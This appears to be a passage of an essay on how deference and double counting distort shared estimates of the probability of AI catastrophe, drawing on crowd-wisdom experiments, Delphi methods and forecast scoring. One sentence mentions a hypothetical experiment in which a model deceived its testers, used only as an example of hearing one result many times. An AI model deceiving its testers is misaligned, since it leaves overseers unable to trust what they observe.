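Many decisions about AI risk are also as coarse as "works" or "fails". An engineer who sees five friends leave their jobs for AI safety research can't tell whether they think the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 50%. She may not know whether the last three left mainly because the first two had. If she then leaves because they did, the next person won't see her doubts. A cascade of career changes could therefore develop even among people who would honestly report very different probabilities if asked.

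Estimates of p(doom) themselves fit the cascade model less well. They are numbers, so they can move a little when someone learns something. People have also published their reasons at great length, so others don't have to guess from a verdict what they found. New models and experiments keep arriving, and each can do what the university's examination did to the testers. A single cascade would also produce agreement, whereas published estimates range from below 1% to above 95%. (There could still be several smaller cascades, one among people who mostly listen to pessimists and another among people who mostly listen to sceptics.)

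Publishing reasons doesn't restore the open vote's 94% accuracy either. That figure depends on the testers' mistakes being unrelated, but people who have read the same few essays are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Double counting fits p(doom) much better. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 60%. Three podcast hosts, whose independent impressions are 10%, each move halfway towards her and say 35%. A listener who averages all four stated estimates gets about 41%, but the average of the four people's independent impressions is 22.5%. This example has the same structure as the container experiment, with the researcher as computer A and the hosts as the intermediaries.

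The listener is worse off than the participants in that experiment, because nobody has told him how the hosts arrived at their figures. A host who says 35% may have started at 10% and gone halfway, or started at 30% and moved only a sixth of the way. More precise numbers wouldn't help him tell which, and the hosts' reasons would help only if the hosts also said how much of the 35% rested on them. He may also count new evidence more than once. If six podcasts discuss one experiment in which a model deceived its testers, he may feel that he has heard of six experiments. An optimistic researcher whose estimate was 1% could pull the hosts and the listener too far the other way.

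Counting experts doesn't solve the problem, because both the number of experts who hold a view and their certainty can be products of deference. If 10,000 people all trust the same 100, they may add very little to what the 100 know. This limitation applies to a sensible rule of thumb from a commenter under *Dangers of deference*, who suggests deferring by default in a field where 10,000 experts are at least 95% certain, but looking at the evidence oneself where 100 experts are about 60% certain. The commenter puts many areas of AI safety in the second group and thinks effective altruists tend to defer there anyway.

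Fame can make this worse over time. According to the post, people sometimes choose whom to defer to based on who already has the most followers. When a newcomer defers to the most-cited researcher for that reason, the next newcomer sees slightly more people who agree with that researcher.

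## Whether stating independent impressions protects the group

If the three podcast hosts had each told their listener the 10% they started from, he would have averaged the four figures and reached 22.5% instead of 41%. This is why Lewis thinks an independent impression is usually the more useful number to publish. How much the group gains depends on why its members' impressions differ and on what listeners do with them.

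### The logic team

*Six Roles for Inclination* describes a case in which a group does better if its members ignore their best player. Ash and Violet belong to a logic team of five. Each player votes for one of two answers, and the team scores a point if at least three vote correctly. Suppose Violet is right 90% of the time, the other four are each right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If everyone copies Violet, the team is right 90% of the time. If they all vote for their own answers, the team wins when Violet and at least two others are right, or when Violet is wrong and at least three others are right. The chance of that is

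0.9 × 0.949 + 0.1 × 0.738 ≈ 0.928.

So the team beats its best player by almost three points, even though the other four are much less reliable. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. If voters are each right more often than not and vote independently, the majority vote of a larger group is more reliable than that of a smaller one.

Ash may therefore have a reason to vote for p while believing that Violet's answer, not-p, is probably correct. Ash's vote matters only when the other four split two against two. In that case three players, including Ash, have concluded p, and only Violet and one other have concluded not-p. With the figures above, the two sides are exactly balanced. Three players who are each right three times in four give odds of 27 to 1 for p, while Violet's 9 to 1 and her ally's 3 to 1 give 27 to 1 against it. Ash could copy Violet without lowering the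 team's accuracy, as long as nobody else did. Once a second player copies her, Violet controls three of the five votes and the team's accuracy drops to 90%. If Violet were right only 85% of the time, Ash should vote for p even if nobody else would copy Violet.

Copying the best player works better than voting independently when that player is far better than the rest. If Violet is right 99% of the time and the others 60%, an independent vote is right only 82% of the time. Copying can also work better when the players' mistakes coincide. Suppose Violet fails only on advanced problems that none of her teammates can solve either. The others can then never correct her mistakes, but they can still outvote her when she is right, and an independent vote is right about 88.5% of the time.

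A logic team can check past results to find its most reliable player. People worried about AI catastrophe have no such record, so a community that copies whoever seems most reliable may be copying one of its less reliable members. That is a reason to prefer independent votes, but people who state a p(doom) aren't voting, and someone still has to combine their numbers. Barnett warns against simply averaging impressions, because the right way to combine them depends on how reliable each person is and how correlated their errors are.

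### What shared reading does to a crowd

Lewis's thermometers were ten times as accurate in a group of a hundred as they were singly, but only because their errors were unrelated. To see what happens otherwise, suppose each of n people makes an error with variance σ² (the average squared size of the error), and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When we add the n errors together, the individual errors contribute nσ² to the variance of the total and the pairs contribute n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

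σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

An average of k unrelated estimates has a variance of σ²/k, so the n related estimates are worth

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

unrelated ones. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, k is 100/50.5, or about 2. A million people would be worth no more than two, because k can never exceed 1/ρ. A correlation of 0.5 means that half the variance comes from a mistake everyone shares. Averaging cancels the other half and leaves the shared mistake untouched.

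The error in an estimate of the probability of extinction has to mean its distance from the figure someone would reach by judging the available evidence well. Nobody can measure that distance, so nobody knows how correlated people's errors about AI are, and 0.5 is only an assumption. But even a correlation of 0.1 would make 100 estimates only as informative as about nine independent ones. People who learned the subject from the same few writers, and heard arguments that had passed through the same filters, could easily have errors at least that correlated.

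The same method shows how much a group gains when its members state their impressions. Suppose one of the 100 is a famous writer, no more reliable than the others, and the other 99 each move their estimates halfway towards hers before stating them. The table gives the number of unrelated estimates whose average would be as accurate as the average of all 100.

| What the 100 people state | Errors unrelated | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
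|---|---|---|
| Their independent impressions | 100 | 2.0 |
| Their credences after 99 have moved halfway towards the writer | 3.9 | 1.6 |

If the members of a group have thought about AI separately but all defer to one writer, their stated credences leave out almost everything they know. Publishing their independent impressions would recover that information. It would hardly help if they had all read the same essays, because separating impressions from all-things-considered credences keeps copied conclusions out of the average but doesn't remove the influence of shared arguments.

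A wide range of answers can hide shared error. The 59 leaders at the 2026 summit gave probabilities with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. If their errors were independent, their average would typically be off by about three points, which is 24 divided by the square root of 59. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the shared error alone would typically be about 24 points. This error wouldn't show in the spread, because it would push every answer in the same direction.

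People need different evidence to reduce the shared error. One might repeat an experiment on deception, another might read the sceptics first, and a third might ask an engineer who has never visited LessWrong. Stating impressions helps a little if people also say what they read, because others can then see how much their reading overlaps.

### What happens when groups share their estimates

Researchers have often tested whether people should see one another's estimates, but with questions that have known answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve. The students gave five estimates for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's individual answers for others, and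 no information about the group's answers for the rest. They earned money for accurate estimates, but not for agreeing with one another.

When students saw other people's answers, their own moved closer together, but the group's collective error hardly changed. The truth tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. The word "undermine" in the title is a little strong, since the collective error fell slightly if anything. The person most at risk is an outsider who sees twelve similar answers and takes the agreement as a sign of accuracy. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* describes the same risk for AI. People who keep hearing one view may hold it too firmly, and those who talk to each other most may converge for no good reason. (Clarke adds that the second effect can be useful, because it produces groups that do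 serious work on different assumptions.)

The influence in Zurich was also mild. The students sat in separate cubicles and didn't know who had given which answer, so they couldn't defer to an expert. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested what happens when some people have more influence than others. They randomly assigned participants to a network in which everybody had the same number of contacts, a network with a few central figures, or a control group. Participants did tasks such as guessing the number of gumballs in a jar, and answered before and after seeing their contacts' estimates.

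Becker's (2018) dissertation, which includes this experiment, reports that the average became more accurate when everyone had equal influence. When the network had central figures, the group's accuracy depended on theirs. A community in which most people listen to five or six well-known researchers is much more like the second network.

Equal influence can improve an average even though no new information enters the group, because more accurate people tend to give less weight to what others say. Suppose the true number is 100. Ann says 100 and stays there, while Bob says 60 and then moves halfway towards her, to 80. Their average rises from 80 to 90. Bob's willingness to move was evidence that he was unsure, and an observer who saw only the original estimates would have missed it.

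*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) describes a method that finds the people who move least after seeing others' estimates and uses those people's estimates to improve the group's answer. Someone who reports both her independent impression and her all-things-considered credence supplies the information this method needs, because the gap between the two shows how far she moved. Applying the method to AI catastrophe would be risky, though. Sticking to a guess about the number of gumballs in a jar may reflect careful counting, but someone who won't move from a 95% or 0.1% chance of extinction may simply be stubborn, and no one can check her estimate against the right answer.

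Sharing estimates can help individuals while it harms the group. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, explain this with an identity that always holds for squared errors:

average individual error = error of the group's average + variance of the estimates.

Suppose the truth is 10 and two people guess 4 and 18. Their squared errors are 36 and 64, which average 50, but the average of their guesses is 11, which has a squared error of 1. After talking, they revise their guesses to 11 and 15. Their squared errors are now 1 and 25, so the average individual error has fallen from 50 to 13. But the average of their guesses is now 13, so the group's squared error has risen from 1 to 9.

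Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers, including the Zurich experiment and the one with central figures. Estimates moved closer together in 90% of the trials. People who revised their estimates were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, often even when their group's average got worse. In the network with central figures, however, people who revised did no better than chance when the group's average got worse. The most accurate quarter of participants benefited about as much as everyone else, although the data gave only a rough way to identify real experts.

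This seems to me the best experimental support for keeping both numbers, although none of the experiments asked anyone to do so.

The two guessers could record 4 and 18 for anyone who wants to average them, and use the average, 11, for their own decisions. The error of the group's estimate would then stay at 1, and their average individual error would also be 1, compared with 13 after talking.

But averaging the original estimates isn't always best. In Zurich, the students' first guesses at Switzerland's population density had a mean of 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184, because a few students guessed wildly high. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that concentrating influence in a few people tended to help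 when the first estimates had a long tail like this and to hurt when they didn't. An influential person picked at random is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers, so following that person can be more accurate than taking the mean. But using the median also limits the effect of wild guesses, and the Zurich students' median was 130. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so nobody's p(doom) can distort an average as badly as those guesses did, though a few high answers can still dominate the mean if most people say one in a million.

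### Sealed estimates and the Delphi method

An organiser who wants independent estimates can collect each person's before showing them anyone else's. The Delphi method, which the MIT survey of 272 experts used, begins this way, but participants then revise their estimates in later rounds.

Stopping after the sealed round keeps the estimates independent but wastes evidence that people hold separately. Finney's two coin-watchers, for instance, would each submit 1/2 and need a second round to work out that both coins landed heads. A few people are also less likely to dominate in Delphi than in open discussion. Almaatouq and colleagues treat Delphi as relatively decentralised, whereas in ordinary conversation the most talkative or persuasive people gain influence even when everyone is formally equal.

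Anonymity doesn't prevent people from copying each other. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes laboratory tests of a version of Delphi in which participants learned very little about one another. They still influenced each other substantially, even on purely logical questions. How well a group did depended strongly on whether the question was tricky, meaning that people were likely to answer it confidently and wrongly. Most of the learning came from participants who were willing to say they were undecided. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe may well be a tricky question in this sense, since some pessimists and some sceptics are very confident, and they can't all be right.

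An organiser could get the advantages of both methods by publishing the sealed answers alongside the final ones. It would help to show participants only one another's reasons in the second round and the numbers in the third. Changes in the second round would then come mostly from arguments, and changes in the third mostly from deference. The separation wouldn't be perfect, because participants could roughly infer a writer's estimate from how frightening her reasons are. A sealed round also can't undo earlier influence on someone who, for example, has heard Yudkowsky's estimate for years.

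### Who gains by stating an impression

Richard Ngo argued in the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that a person who publishes her independent impressions helps others but may damage her own reputation. If people judge forecasters by their track records, they will favour those who state all-things-considered credences over those who state independent impressions. Ngo called the result a "vicious cycle", in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring, and the original thinkers lose influence.

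The Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts, shows how large the penalty can be. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose the consensus gives each of a set of events a 20% chance, and one in five of them happens. Someone who repeats the consensus scores 0.16 on average, while a researcher who publishes an independent impression of 60% each time scores 0.32. She gets the worse score even if she would have bet at 20% all along and supplied some of the arguments behind the consensus.

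Keeping separate records for the two kinds of estimate, as Katja Grace suggested, would remove this penalty. The researcher would have to label each figure when she gives it, because otherwise anyone could excuse a failed prediction by calling it an impression afterwards. Her record of impressions would still count against her when others decide whose impressions deserve weight, but not when they assess her judgement about what to bet on.

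The conflict between individual and group also appears in a simulation that one forum user described but hadn't published. People guess a cow's weight in turn, and each guess mixes the person's own observation with the average of all the guesses so far. The more people rely on the average, the more slowly the group approaches the right answer, though it gets there eventually unless they defer completely. Individuals do best when everyone gives the average about 78% of the weight in their guess. When everyone gives it less than that, any one person would do better by deferring completely, so everyone has a reason to defer more than is good for the group.

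This rule gives the early guessers a lot of influence. If the first person reports her own observation and everyone after her gives the average 78% of the weight, her observation still makes up about 39% of the average after a hundred guesses, compared with 1% if everybody announced what they saw. The conflict arises because each person has to use one number both to inform the group and as her own best estimate. If people announced their own observations and privately relied on the average, the group would learn as fast as possible and each of them would benefit. The percentages depend on the model, which assumes that people's errors are unrelated and that someone can weigh the cow.

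People may also claim an impression they don't have. *Tools for deferring gracefully* describes a norm in a few communities that people who disagree should either debate the question or change their minds. Someone who believes AI is dangerous because she trusts Carol can't defend that belief in a debate, so she has to leave, do a lot of research, or pretend. A senior researcher may unintentionally add to the pressure if she takes a newcomer's agreement as a sign of good judgement, because the newcomer then has a reason to present her opinion as one he reached himself.

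Requiring everyone to state an impression would make this worse, because the history teacher would have to invent one. Benson-Tilsen recommends letting people say they haven't studied the question and refer anyone who wants to change their mind to Carol for a debate. Leaders with many followers should face stricter demands to defend their views, though Benson-Tilsen calls this fraught if they never asked for followers. In the Delphi experiments, the people who answered "I don't know" learned the most, which suggests another reason to accept that answer.

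### What the listener will do with the number

Lewis's advice assumes that listeners will combine what they hear with other people's impressions. Barnett states the same assumption explicitly in the case of doctors. If a patient plans to weigh a second opinion equally with the first, the second doctor should give her own assessment, even if she thinks her colleague's is more likely to be right. But a patient who intends to follow whatever the second doctor says needs to know which assessment that doctor thinks is more likely to be right.

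The engineer faces the same choice. Her impression is 5%, her three friends each say 30%, and she has settled on 20%. One listener is a colleague with an impression of 10% who has already talked to those three friends and gives everyone equal weight. Another is a newcomer who has asked nobody else. The newcomer adopts the only figure she gives or, if she gives both, the one she would act on.

| What the engineer says | The colleague's estimate | The newcomer's estimate |
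|---|---|---|
| "5%" | 21% | 5% |
| "20%" | 24% | 20% |
| "5% from my own reading, but 20% after hearing three friends who say 30%" | 21% | 20% |

If she gives only her impression, she saves the colleague from a three-point error but leaves the newcomer fifteen points below her own best estimate. Double counting can cause much larger errors when dozens of people repeat a borrowed figure, so the newcomer's error won't always be the larger one. But the impression is a poor choice for an audience that won't do any averaging.

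Most of the public is in the newcomer's position. If a well-known researcher says "40%", many listeners will think experts have established that figure, even if she meant only that the arguments strike her that way and she would bet at 10%. An unlabelled low impression can mislead just as badly by reassuring people. When Evan Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10%, listeners couldn't tell from the number alone how much of it came from his own reasoning. In public, a speaker should probably give the credence she would act on first and then her impression, though she can reverse the order among specialists comparing notes.

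Giving both numbers without naming sources solves only part of the problem. The colleague would know that other people had moved the engineer from 5% to 20%, but not that he had already spoken to those people himself. Benson-Tilsen points out that naming sources also helps people contain bad information. If someone says that a drug causes brain bleeds, a listener who knows that the study behind the claim was botched can discard it only if the speaker names the study. The same goes for a p(doom) that rests on a misread experiment or on an estimate its author has since withdrawn.

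Clarke's sample statements about AI timelines are easy to adapt to AI catastrophe. Someone might say, "I put my own numbers into a friend's six-step model and got 8%, but I haven't checked whether the steps make sense." Another person might say, "I say 20% because Maya does, and she has thought about it more than anyone else I know." Either statement takes a few seconds longer than a bare percentage, but listeners can then tell whether to count the estimate as the speaker's own or as someone else's.

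Clarke also advises listeners to ask how a person arrived at their estimate. In 2022, one commenter who had been trying this for about a year, mostly online, reported that people seldom said whom they were deferring to, even when asked. Some replied that they had "just heard a lot of people saying this". A listener who gets that answer learns that the view is popular, but shouldn't count the speaker as another person who has examined it.
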